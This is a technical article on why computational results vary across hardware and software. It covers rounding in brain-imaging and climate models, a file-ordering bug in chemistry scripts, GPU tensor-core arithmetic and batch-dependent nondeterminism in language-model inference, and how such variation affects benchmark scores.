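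They also varied t in steps of two. The match with the real updates barely changed for t between 53 and 21. The pipeline began to fail when t fell below 13, and about half the runs with t between 1 and 11 crashed. Salari and colleagues infer that the pipeline could run entirely in FP32 without losing precision, although about 88 percent of its calls to the math library use double precision.

This seems to conflict with Glatard and colleagues, who recommended double precision for the sensitive parts of a pipeline and expected it to solve most of the problems. Most of the function calls in this experiment already used double precision, yet the results had fewer than 8 reliable bits. But the other 12 percent used FP32, and whenever t was 24 or more, those calls received noise at the 24th digit regardless of the setting for double precision. That noise alone might have produced the variation.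 To find out, researchers would have to convert those calls to double precision and run the test again.

### One alignment program on nine processor models

Changing the operating system usually changes the math library too, so it reveals little about the processor's effect. *The Impact of Hardware Variability on Applications Packaged with Docker and Guix* (Vila, Medernach and colleagues, 2024) kept the packaged software the same and changed the hardware. It tested FLIRT, the part of FSL that aligns one brain scan with another by shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing it. FLIRT adjusts these movements step by step until the scans match as well as possible, so a small difference early in the search can change the final alignment.

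In *Application Deployment Strategies*, Medernach, Vila and colleagues packaged FLIRT with Docker, a common system for making container images, and with Guix, a package manager that records how to build a program and everything it depends on. They tested it on 148 scans from 39 healthy people. Camarasu-Pop, who took part in the work, says they ran one Docker executable and four Guix executables on each of nine clusters with different processor models, for a total of 45 experiments.

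For each experiment, the team combined the 148 results into one file and computed its checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file changes. The 45 experiments produced only four checksums. The processors fell into two groups, those with AVX2 vector instructions and those without. The same packaged executable gave bitwise identical results on every processor model within a group, but its results differed between the groups.

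A container image therefore did not guarantee identical bits across the nine processor models, but models in the same group gave identical results. Reproducing this program's results exactly requires a processor from the same group, which is much easier to arrange than an identical machine. The experiment does not show which instruction was responsible. Processors with AVX2 generally also have FMA, so either the order of additions or the number of roundings could have made the difference, and Camarasu-Pop says a finer analysis is still needed.

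Changing the processor moved the aligned scans by 0.1 mm on average and 0.5 mm at most, and rotated them by 0.02 degrees on average and 0.2 degrees at most. Vila and colleagues call these effects moderate, but add that they might matter when FLIRT provides the starting point for further processing, as it often does.

Vila and colleagues also compared the effects of the processor, the packaged software and random rounding, a form of Monte Carlo arithmetic. All three caused changes of similar size, but the changes were not correlated, so a scan whose result changed a lot on another processor did not necessarily change a lot under random rounding. Researchers can therefore use random noise on one machine to estimate the typical size of hardware differences, but not to predict a particular machine's result for a particular scan.

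According to Medernach and colleagues, developers who want bit-identical results on all processors would have to freeze every software and compiler version, switch off compiler optimisations and prevent libraries from choosing code to suit the processor. They doubt this is worthwhile on a large scale or over many years, because nobody can freeze a computing environment forever.

### A tolerance built from rounding errors

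If developers allow results to vary, they need a way to tell harmless variation from a real change in the program. In *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023) used rounding to set how much variation to accept. They worked with fMRIPrep, a popular program that prepares brain scans for analysis. Its developers had promised that one series of versions would give stable results for several years, so that researchers could follow the same patients over time.

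Chatelain and colleagues took version 20.2.1 as the reference. For each of eight people, they ran it 30 times while randomly adding or subtracting one ulp from the results of the math library. This gave them a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the brightness of every voxel. They then ran the version under test once, without noise, and calculated for each voxel with brightness x:

z = (x − μ) / σ

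An image fails the test if any voxel is too far from its mean. An image has about a million voxels, so even a good one would fail at the usual 5 percent threshold for each voxel. Chatelain and colleagues therefore divided the 5 percent by the number of voxels, which lowers the threshold for each voxel to 1 in 20 million, or a z of about 5.45.

Images from versions 20.2.0 to 20.2.4 passed the test for all eight people, and images from version 20.2.5 onwards failed. Chatelain and colleagues worked with the fMRIPrep developers and traced the failures to a deliberate change in how version 20.2.5 filled in values when it converted one kind of brain map to another grid. The new method copied the nearest value instead of blending the surrounding ones.

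The approach is weak where the reference program is itself unstable, because σ is large there and a new version can change the result a great deal and still pass. Chatelain and colleagues found that between 2.5 and 8.5 of the 12 bits in the data were reliable, depending on the person and the amount of smoothing. The reference version's own images passed the test only after heavy smoothing. Most people's scans required a blur of 15 mm, while researchers usually use less than 8 mm, and smoothing hides small local changes.

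The threshold may cause part of this problem, because it is calculated as if the mean and standard deviation estimated from 30 runs were exact. With only 30 runs, about 1 voxel in 100,000 would exceed a z of 5.45 by chance, even if the brightness values followed a normal distribution. Each image would have about ten such voxels, and a single one is enough for the image to fail. More runs would reduce the problem, but each run of fMRIPrep takes a lot of computation.

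Researchers can apply the same idea to neural networks, but altering the math library is not enough because most of a network's arithmetic takes place elsewhere. Chatelain and colleagues mention an earlier neural-network test in which researchers had to add random rounding throughout TensorFlow, the software that ran the network, and the libraries TensorFlow depends on. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026) presents a faster way to measure numerical variability in deep-learning models.

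### Why climate modellers compare ensembles

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two climate simulations with almost the same starting conditions soon produce different weather. Massonnet and colleagues give a doubling time of two to three days for such differences. A rounding error in double precision starts at about 1 part in 2⁵³, so it needs about 53 doublings to become as large as the quantity itself. At that rate, a difference in the last digit changes the simulated weather everywhere within about half a year.

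Climate modellers could avoid this by making every computer do the same operations in the same order, but the model would run more slowly. They also often can't control the compiler, the libraries or the number of processors on a shared supercomputer. A climate projection depends on averages and on how much the weather varies around them, not on whether it rains in Barcelona on a given day in 1860. Those statistics should survive a change in the last digit, even though the daily weather does not.

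According to Massonnet and colleagues, Rosinski and Williamson proposed in 1997 that an atmospheric model moved to a new computer should reproduce the long-term statistics it produced on the old one. To measure how much those statistics vary by chance, researchers run an ensemble on each computer, which is a set of simulations that differ only in tiny changes to their starting conditions. If the difference in statistics between the two computers is no larger than the variation within each ensemble, there is no evidence that the computer affects the results.

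Baker and colleagues (2015) developed such a test for the Community Earth System Model, an American climate model. Temperature, wind and humidity influence one another, so the test took account of how they normally vary together. Massonnet and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive study up to that time, but object that it covered only the atmosphere and one year, while oceans and ice respond more slowly. Servonnat and colleagues (2013) needed about 70 years of simulation with a French model to reliably compare variables such as surface pressure and rainfall.

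### EC-Earth on two supercomputers

Massonnet and colleagues tested two versions of EC-Earth, a model that combines atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, on a Cray supercomputer in Reading and an IBM supercomputer in Barcelona. Both machines used Intel processors and compilers, but the processor models, compiler versions and several libraries differed.

They first checked that each version of the model was deterministic by simulating one year twice on the same machine, with the same program file and a fixed order of communication between the parallel processes. The results were bit-for-bit identical. Without this check, they could not have ruled out that a difference between Reading and Barcelona was ordinary variation between runs.

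Next, they ran five 20-year simulations on each machine. All started from the same atmosphere and sea ice, but each of the five had its own tiny random changes to the sea-surface temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 °C. Each run in Reading had exactly the same starting conditions as its counterpart in Barcelona. The simulations held greenhouse gases and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels to keep real climate change out of the comparison.

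Massonnet and colleagues scored each simulation on 13 variables, including air temperature, rainfall and sea-ice concentration. Each score was the simulation's average distance from a set of reference data. They calculated the distance at each point on the map before averaging, so a region that was too warm could not cancel one that was too cold. This left five scores per machine for each variable. They compared the two machines' scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are without assuming their shape. A variable failed if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

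EC-Earth 3.1 failed on 4 of the 13 variables. If the variables were independent, four or more failures would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Massonnet and colleagues acknowledge that the variables are not independent, so the true probability is higher, but the maps left little doubt that the two machines' results differed by more than chance. The differences centred on the ocean around Antarctica. In September, near the end of the southern winter, the average area of Antarctic sea ice differed between the two machines by more than twice the range among the five runs on either machine.

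Rounding errors would have needed months to grow to that size. Yet the saltiness of the sea surface already differed on the first simulated day, in bands along the Antarctic coast that lined up with the model's grid. Massonnet and colleagues suspect a programming error in the part of the model that handles fresh water flowing off the land. An array there appears not to be properly declared. If so, the compiler fills it with a default value, which can differ between compilers. A change in surface saltiness alters how the ocean mixes, which can prevent ice from forming.

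EC-Earth 3.1 had never run successfully with the Intel compiler option that stops a program when it divides by zero or makes a similar error, which also supports this explanation. Massonnet and colleagues did not confirm the cause, and their protocol can show that two machines produce different climates but not why.

EC-Earth 3.2 passed on all 13 variables. Air temperature differed significantly at about 1 percent of the points on the map, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. This time the two machines also used different compiler settings for floating-point arithmetic, a strict one in Reading and a looser one in Barcelona. The strict setting made the model 3.6 to 3.9 percent slower, and the test did not show that it improved agreement between the machines.

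From these two cases, Massonnet and colleagues conclude that climate modellers should assume a model will give different results on a new computer until a test shows otherwise. The advice reflects how common hidden errors are in programs with millions of lines of code, and how nobody can tell in advance which of them a new compiler will expose. It does not imply that most models fail, since version 3.2 produced statistically indistinguishable climates on different computers. The EC-Earth consortium has made the protocol a standard check for new versions.

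### What an ensemble test can miss

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. With five runs on each machine, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has an 80 percent chance of finding a difference only if the two averages are at least two standard deviations apart. EC-Earth 3.2 could therefore still depend on the computer to a smaller degree that the test would probably miss. Massonnet and colleagues acknowledge that not finding a difference does not prove that none exists.

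Keller, Alerany and Acosta (2025), in *Earth system model replicability*, examined how much this matters using a large set of simulations with a newer version of the American model. Some runs used different data for smoke and gases from burning vegetation, which changes the model's climate, so a good test should detect the change. But the change moved the measurements by only about half a standard deviation, a quarter of the gap that the EC-Earth protocol can reliably find.

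A standard calculation shows that researchers need about 64 runs on each machine, instead of 5, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two averages at the usual 5 percent threshold. Rather than add runs, Keller and colleagues developed measurements that separate the two simulated climates more clearly and statistical tests that respond to smaller differences. They are concerned about these differences because research centres share the work of large projects, so one may simulate a future with high emissions while another simulates one with low emissions. If the choice of computer affects the simulated climate, part of the difference between the two futures will come from the machines.

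The size of the gap a test can detect matters just as much when two evaluators compare safety scores. The number of test items limits the precision of those scores.

### A file-order error in chemistry

In a well-known case from chemistry, results changed with the operating system for a reason unrelated to rounding. A group led by Philip Williams at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa had extracted several new compounds from cyanobacteria and wanted to determine their structures. Chemistry World explains that each compound had eight possible arrangements of the same atoms, which are hard to tell apart with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. This technique measures a number called the chemical shift for individual atoms in a molecule. Chemists calculate the shifts that each candidate structure should have and look for the best match to the measurements.

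For part of this work, the group used Python scripts that Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published in 2014. Vice's *A code glitch may have caused errors* reports that Yuheng Luo, a graduate student, discovered while checking the group's results in 2019 that the same scripts gave different shifts on different computers.

A flexible molecule constantly changes between several shapes, or conformers. The measured shift is an average over them, in which conformers with lower energy count for more. If conformer i has free energy Gᵢ and shift δᵢ, the average is:

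δ = Σ pᵢ · δᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Gᵢ / RT)

R is the gas constant and T the temperature. The energies and shifts came from two different types of output file. As ChemistryViews describes, the scripts relied on the operating system to list both types in the same order, so that each energy would be combined with the shift of the same conformer. Some systems listed the two types in different orders.

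Take an invented molecule with two conformers at room temperature. Conformer A has a shift of 70.0 parts per million (ppm), and its energy is 1 kilocalorie per mole lower than that of conformer B, which has a shift of 71.0 ppm. A then makes up about 84 percent of the mixture and B about 16 percent:

Correct pairing: 0.84 × 70.0 + 0.16 × 71.0 ≈ 70.2 ppm

Swapped pairing: 0.84 × 71.0 + 0.16 × 70.0 ≈ 70.8 ppm

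In the Hawaiʻi group's case, the error was also below 1 ppm. Chemistry World points out that it could be much larger for other molecules, because the script could combine any energy with any shift. The size of the error depends on how much the conformers differ, and calculating with more digits would not reduce it.

The group tested the scripts on four operating systems and got correct results on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, but wrong results on Ubuntu 16 and macOS Mojave. The names of the macOS versions come from an Ars Technica report reproduced in LWN's *Distribution quote of the week*. The scripts could give the same result every time on any one system, so a chemist who used only Ubuntu would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

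Python programmers commonly list files with the function glob. In November 2018, four years after the scripts appeared, *Explain that the orderness of the result of glob is system-dependant (GH-6587)* (2018) added a warning to the Python manual that the file system determines whether the list is sorted. A programmer who tests a script only on a computer that returns sorted lists will not notice that the script doesn't sort them itself.

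The Hawaiʻi group released a corrected version that sorts the files itself and warns users of possible problems. Other researchers had cited the original scripts more than 150 times. Not all of them will have used the code, and the error did not arise on systems that sorted the files correctly. But published papers seldom name the operating system used, so readers usually cannot tell which results the error affected.

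## Why graphics processors and serving software behave differently

The brain-imaging and climate programs described so far ran on ordinary processors. Evaluators usually run large language models on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once. Like ordinary processors, GPUs round their results, so their totals depend on the order of addition. But on a GPU that order can change with the generation of the chip and with which of many versions of the same operation a library chooses. On a shared server, it also changes with the number of requests from other people.

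### How a GPU multiplies matrices

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and multiplies the list by a matrix of weights. If the list has 4,096 numbers, each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 products.

A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each to a streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the GPU's parallel processing units. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip, has 108 SMs. Tensor cores inside each SM multiply and add the numbers. For BF16 numbers on an A100, one tensor-core instruction handles 16 of the 4,096 products, adding eight to a running total and then the next eight. The kernel runs this instruction 256 times to complete the sum. It keeps the running total in FP32 and rounds it to BF16 when it writes the result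 to memory.

This works well if there are enough tiles to occupy every SM. Thinking Machines gives the example of a result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Tiles of 128 by 128 divide it into only 64 pieces, so 44 of the A100's 108 SMs would have nothing to do. To use them, the kernel can split each sum between two SMs and add the two partial sums at the end:

One SM: p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀₉₆, from left to right

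Two SMs: (p₁ + … + p₂₀₄₈) + (p₂₀₄₉ + … + p₄₀₉₆)

Programmers call this split-K because K usually stands for the length of the sum. Kernels can also split the sums in attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens.

Splitting matters most during decoding, when the model writes its response. The engine then processes one new token per request, so the matrix has only as many rows as the batch has requests. During prefill, when the engine reads the prompt, it processes many tokens at once and the matrix has many rows. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, timed six multiplications typical of decoding. Splitting made five of them 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast, so engineers have a strong reason to keep it.

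### Tensor cores follow no published standard

A GPU's ordinary arithmetic units follow IEEE 754, so a fused multiply-add on the same FP32 numbers gives the same bits on every generation. Tensor cores mostly don't follow the standard. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) gives two reasons: rounding after every multiply-add, as the standard requires, would need relatively expensive circuitry, and AI programs tend to tolerate rounding errors. Manufacturers don't document what their chips do instead, so researchers have worked it out from the chips' outputs.

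In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the order in which a chip adds numbers by giving it a huge number X, its negative −X and several copies of a tiny number. A tiny number is lost if the chip adds it while the total is close to X, but stays in the total if the chip adds it after X and −X have cancelled. By moving X and −X to different positions and counting how many tiny numbers remained in the result, they could reconstruct the order. They used similar tests for precision and rounding, then wrote a software model of each instruction and compared it with the real chip on more than a million sets of random inputs. The results matched bit for bit, except in how some invalid results were encoded.

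These tests showed that an Nvidia tensor core adds a group of products in one step. It lines up all the numbers with the largest one, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed number of binary places and adds what remains exactly. It then cuts the total down to FP32. The result therefore depends on the size of the group and the number of places kept, but not on the order within the group. The table shows the results for FP16 and BF16 inputs with FP32 totals. The V100 supports only FP16.

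| Chip | Products per group | Binary places kept | Treatment of the remaining digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | Cut off |
| Nvidia A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | Cut off |
| Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 | Cut off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 (FP16) or 2 (BF16) | All | One rounding to nearest per group |
| AMD MI250X | 4 or 2, added in pairs | As in FP32 | Rounding after each addition |
| AMD MI300X | Up to 8 | 24 | Cut off among products, rounded down when adding the running total |

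The Nvidia rows come from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the last two rows from Xie and colleagues. The MI100 row comes from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026), which corrects an earlier report that the chip kept only three extra digits. Matrix cores are AMD's equivalent of tensor cores.

One extra binary place can decide whether a small number counts at all. Take this sum of four products in FP16:

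65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is about 0.002. The largest product lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so the smallest value the A100's 24 places can hold is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that, so the A100 drops both and returns 0. The H100's 25 places can hold values down to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so it cuts each 0.001 to that value and returns about 0.00195.

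The sum comes from Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026). *Hawkeye* reports 0 for an L40S and 0.0020 for an A100. These different results conflict with the paper's finding that the two chips' tensor cores have the same structure. The rules predict 0.0020 for an H100, so the example may name the wrong chip.

Results can differ by more between chips from different manufacturers. Xie and colleagues calculated 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001, with the last number as the running total. AMD's MI300X returned −0.25, while instructions that cut off digits or round to nearest return 0. Each product is 2²², and 24 binary places below that reach only to 0.25. The MI300X rounds down, so any tiny negative number becomes −0.25.

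Both examples rely on large numbers that cancel, and ordinary inputs produce much smaller differences. Cooper and colleagues ran nine matrix multiplications on tensor cores in TF32, a format with 11 significant binary digits, using the same kernel settings on each chip. The A100 and L40S results were bit-for-bit identical in all nine, consistent with the table, while the H100 results differed from both in all nine. The largest difference was about 1 part in 100,000 of the output's size. That is far smaller than the spacing between BF16 numbers, but it can still change the rounded result when a total lies close to the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 numbers.

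The gap between generations is wider for the 8-bit format FP8. The FP8 instructions of the L40S and H100 generations keep only 13 binary places, according to Xie and colleagues, while the newer Blackwell chips keep 25. If the largest product is between 1 and 2, an H100 discards anything below about 0.0001, while a Blackwell B200 keeps numbers about 4,000 times smaller.

Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make matrix multipliers on different devices give the same results. No program can change the arithmetic inside these units, but a program can avoid them and use the slower standard arithmetic instead.

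The differences are also predictable. Badash and colleagues used an ordinary processor to reproduce, bit for bit, multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on three generations of Nvidia GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) imitated whole blocks of the model Qwen3-4B, including the order in which the kernels add numbers. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's. The match also required a table of the GPU's approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, which can differ from the correctly rounded values by up to 2 ulp.

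### Libraries choose a different kernel for each chip

Tensor cores determine the order of only a few additions at a time, and software determines the rest. Most programs for Nvidia chips use Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which contains many matrix-multiplication kernels and chooses one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Nvidia does not publish the rules for this choice.

Cooper and colleagues tested its effect with seven multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using the same software versions on each. They generated the inputs on the CPU so that each GPU received the same bits. They stored weights in BF16 or FP32 but calculated in FP32, following a method Yuan and colleagues had proposed to reduce rounding differences.

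| Chips compared | Multiplications with identical bits |
|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 0 of 7 |
| A100 and H100 | 3 of 7 |
| L40S and H100 | 2 of 7 |
| All three | 0 of 7 |

When two chips gave different results, between 88 and 99 percent of the numbers in the output differed, though by at most 5 parts in a million of the output's size. The A100 and L40S gave different results every time, although their tensor cores work identically. These calculations used standard FP32 units, not the tensor cores, so the choice of kernel is the likely cause. In the TF32 test, where the kernel settings were the same, the two chips' results matched every time. Fixing only the arithmetic or only the kernel is therefore not enough to get identical bits on every chip.

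Some programs choose a kernel with an autotuner, which times several configurations on the local chip and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues gave an autotuner 72 candidates, which combined 18 tile arrangements with four ways of splitting the sum. It chose the same configuration on all three chips for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single A100, the choice changed for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast and the measured times varied slightly.

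A different configuration does not always change the result. The autotuned kernels gave identical bits on all three chips for 7 of the 9 shapes, because most settings in this test affected only the speed. The number of pieces in a split sum did affect the bits. A common rule chooses this number to keep all the SMs busy. For one multiplication, it gave 2 pieces on the A100 (108 SMs), 8 on the L40S (142 SMs) and 16 on the H100 (114 SMs).

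Updating the library can have a similar effect on a single chip. When Cankaya switched from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software on an A100, the intermediate results of the model Qwen 2.5 7B changed by 1 to 5 percent. The newer version selected different kernels, and the differences accumulated from layer to layer. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed no bits, because that update did not affect the A100's kernels.

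### Other people's requests change the order of addition

The same prompt can give different answers at temperature 0, even on one chip with one set of software. Thinking Machines argues that a common explanation, which it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, misses the main cause. According to this hypothesis, totals change at random because a GPU's threads finish in an unpredictable order. The company's engineers multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

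Thread timing affects a sum only if the kernel uses atomic additions, in which each SM adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Cooper and colleagues used atomic additions to run six split multiplications 50 times each on three chips, and in 15 of the 18 cases all 50 results differed. When the kernel instead stored the partial sums and added them in a fixed order, repeated runs gave identical results and were slightly faster. According to Thinking Machines, a language model normally generates text without atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also calls them uncommon in this setting and identifies changes in the batch as a central source of variation.

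A server processes several requests together as a batch, and each request adds rows to the matrix. *CoRun* (2026) illustrates the effect with a kernel that sums rows of numbers. With one row, the kernel splits the sum between two SMs so neither is idle. With four rows, there is enough work without splitting, so each SM sums whole rows. The first row contains the same numbers in both cases, but its total can differ in the last digits.

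A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Most standard matrix-multiplication kernels are not batch-invariant. Cooper and colleagues computed the same row at twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64. With cuBLAS, the row's bits differed from the single-request result at eleven of the twelve sizes, for all six matrix shapes and all three GPUs.

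A server given the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers. An evaluator usually cannot see or control the other requests in a batch, so the answers appear to vary at random. Thinking Machines points out that this also applies to servers that use ordinary processors, because their programs can adapt to the batch size too.

The Feynman test, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, supports this explanation. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical. This test alone could not rule out atomic additions as the cause, since the new kernels did not use those either. Cankaya kept the usual kernels and found that repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the batch size, software and GPU model stayed the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies also produced matching results.

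Some models whose weights were compressed to small integers were exceptions. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one vLLM kernel but not with another. Cankaya found atomic additions in the first kernel's code. Cankaya also traced variation in Kimi-K2-Thinking's results to the step that converts its 4-bit weights back into numbers with more bits. An evaluator who tests a compressed model may therefore see variation that controlling batch size cannot remove.

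Cankaya also found that only the number of neighbouring requests affected the output bits, not their content. Some batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical bits. In prefill, when the engine processes the prompt, the effect of batch size disappeared above about 4,000 tokens, probably because larger matrices no longer changed the kernel choice. Many harmful requests in safety tests are only a sentence or two long, so batch size still affects their prefill.

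### Caches, several GPUs and mixture-of-experts models

An engine can also process the same prompt in different pieces. With prefix caching, it saves intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Thinking Machines describes an attention kernel that adds terms in blocks of 32. For a prompt of 128 tokens and an empty cache, it uses four full blocks. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it uses five:

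Empty cache: 32 + 32 + 32 + 32

80 tokens cached: (32 + 32 + 16) + (32 + 16)

The same terms are grouped differently, so the second run of a test can differ from the first simply because the first run filled the cache. Engines that process long prompts in chunks can cause the same problem.

Large models often need several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix, and the GPUs add their partial results together in an operation called all-reduce. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the terms are grouped, and the method of combining them also matters. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists ring all-reduce, in which partial sums pass from one GPU to the next, as dependent on batch size, while tree all-reduce can be batch-invariant with the right settings. Giving each GPU a group of complete layers avoids these extra sums. Cankaya ran Mistral Small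 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got the same bits each time.

Mixture-of-experts models have layers containing many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token through different weights before the model has chosen a word. The routing itself is not random, however. When Cankaya ran mixture-of-experts models repeatedly under fixed conditions, all except Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has compressed weights, gave identical token probabilities every time.

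### Short number formats and a choice at every token

Rounding differences matter more in language models than in most scientific programs, partly because language models use less precise numbers. The brain-imaging and climate programs mainly used 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, whereas language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered mathematics and science questions with greedy decoding. Over 2.6 million tokens, the typical gap between the two highest token scores was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But about 1 percent of tokens had a gap below 0.1, meaning the first choice was at most about 1.1 times as probable as the second, and about 1 in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. Between two chips, the gap for the same token typically changed by 0.063 in BF16, but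 by only about 0.00002 to 0.00004 in FP32.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how often the text will change. A token changes if the shift is larger than the gap and in the direction that favours the second choice, which happens about half the time:

p = ½ · P(gap < shift)

share of answers that change = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For small gaps, the probability is proportional to the shift, with a factor between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. With a factor of 0.1 and the typical BF16 shift, p is about 0.003. A 500-token answer would then change about 79 percent of the time. With an FP32 shift of 0.00002, it would change about once in 2,000 times. When Cooper and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to their experiments, the predicted rate was typically 1.5 times the measured one.

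Since the probability is proportional to the shift, making the shift ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer. Only identical scores rule out changed tokens entirely. The figures measure changes in the text, many of which would not change a judge's verdict. The figures also come from small models, mostly on reasoning tasks with long answers. A 20-token refusal has far fewer chances to change, although an early change may matter more.

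Gond and colleagues measured how quickly answers diverge after the first changed token. They generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, first one request at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. In most of the answers that diverged, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second. This comparison is strict because it matches tokens by position, so one extra word can make the rest of an answer count as different even if the wording is the same.

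### What carries over from scientific computing

The initial differences have the same cause as in scientific programs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) covers both fields and identifies parallel sums as one of the largest sources of variation in the GPU functions of PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library.

The differences also grow in ways already seen in scientific computing. In the brain-imaging program that outlined deep structures, a last-digit difference probably changed how many times a loop ran. Greedy decoding has a similar branch at every token, and the result becomes part of the next input. Climate models also feed each result into the next step, but their small differences grow gradually, while two runs of a language model can produce the same text for 100 tokens and then suddenly diverge. Evaluators who only need a score can still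 do what climate modellers do and compare averages over many runs.

Using identical software does less to make results reproducible on a GPU than it did for the alignment program FLIRT, where one packaged program gave identical bits on all processors with AVX2. A container image can include cuBLAS, PyTorch and the inference engine, but cuBLAS still selects its kernels to suit the chip. The image also doesn't determine how many requests arrive at once. *CertiSum* (2026) distinguishes results that repeat from run to run, which require only a fixed order of addition, from results that agree across hardware. Two chips that add in different fixed orders can each produce the same result on every run, yet produce different results from each other.

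### What the host computer still does

The operating system and processor of the computer hosting the GPU affect the arithmetic much less than they did in brain imaging. The two A100s that gave Cankaya identical results came from different companies and used different connections to their hosts. But the host can still affect an evaluation in several ways.

The host's math library can affect results if the engine uses it to prepare numbers for the GPU. Many models encode a token's position with sines and cosines, and the CUDA versions of these functions differ slightly from those in the GNU library. Cankaya had to copy the CUDA versions to reproduce the GPU's bits. If an engine calculates the table of sines and cosines on the host instead, any rounding differences would come from the host's library.

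The host's processor also runs the scheduler, the part of the engine that groups requests into batches. A slower or busier processor can release requests at different times, which changes the batch sizes and so the order of addition on the GPU. If the evaluator runs the whole model on the host's processor, as llama.cpp allows, the earlier points about vector width, thread counts and math libraries also apply.

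Finally, the host prepares the prompt, and a difference at this stage can look like a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues found that the chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others, and up to 37.6 percent of the answers differed when otherwise none would have. The team held the date constant for the reported experiments.

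## Experiments on benchmark scores

A changed token often leaves a benchmark score unchanged. Researchers have measured how much scores vary by running the same test on the same checkpoint under different computing conditions. Most of these researchers used mathematics, science and programming questions, which a program can mark without a judge model.

### Twelve configurations of one test

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The prompts and the engine, vLLM, stayed the same, and the models used greedy decoding. Two were ordinary chat models, which could use up to 2,048 tokens per question. The other two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and could use up to 32,768 tokens.

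The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
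| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The study's best-known result, "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is the first number in the table. It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. When only the batch size varied, on four L40S GPUs, the first model's three BF16 scores had a standard deviation of 13.47 points. The test has 30 questions, so the highest and lowest scores must have been seven or eight questions apart, a difference of at least 23 points.

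The size of the test explains much of this. One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24 but only 0.2 points on MATH500. For the first model, the BF16 standard deviation was about 3 questions on AIME'24 and 5 on MATH500, so the MATH500 score was steadier even though the number of correct answers varied more.

Answer lengths also varied across the 12 configurations. For the first model, the standard deviation of answer length on the same AIME'24 question was about 9,200 tokens, averaged over the questions. For the two ordinary models, it was 211 and 119 tokens. Researchers trying to make reasoning models more concise could mistake the effect of changing GPUs for an improvement.

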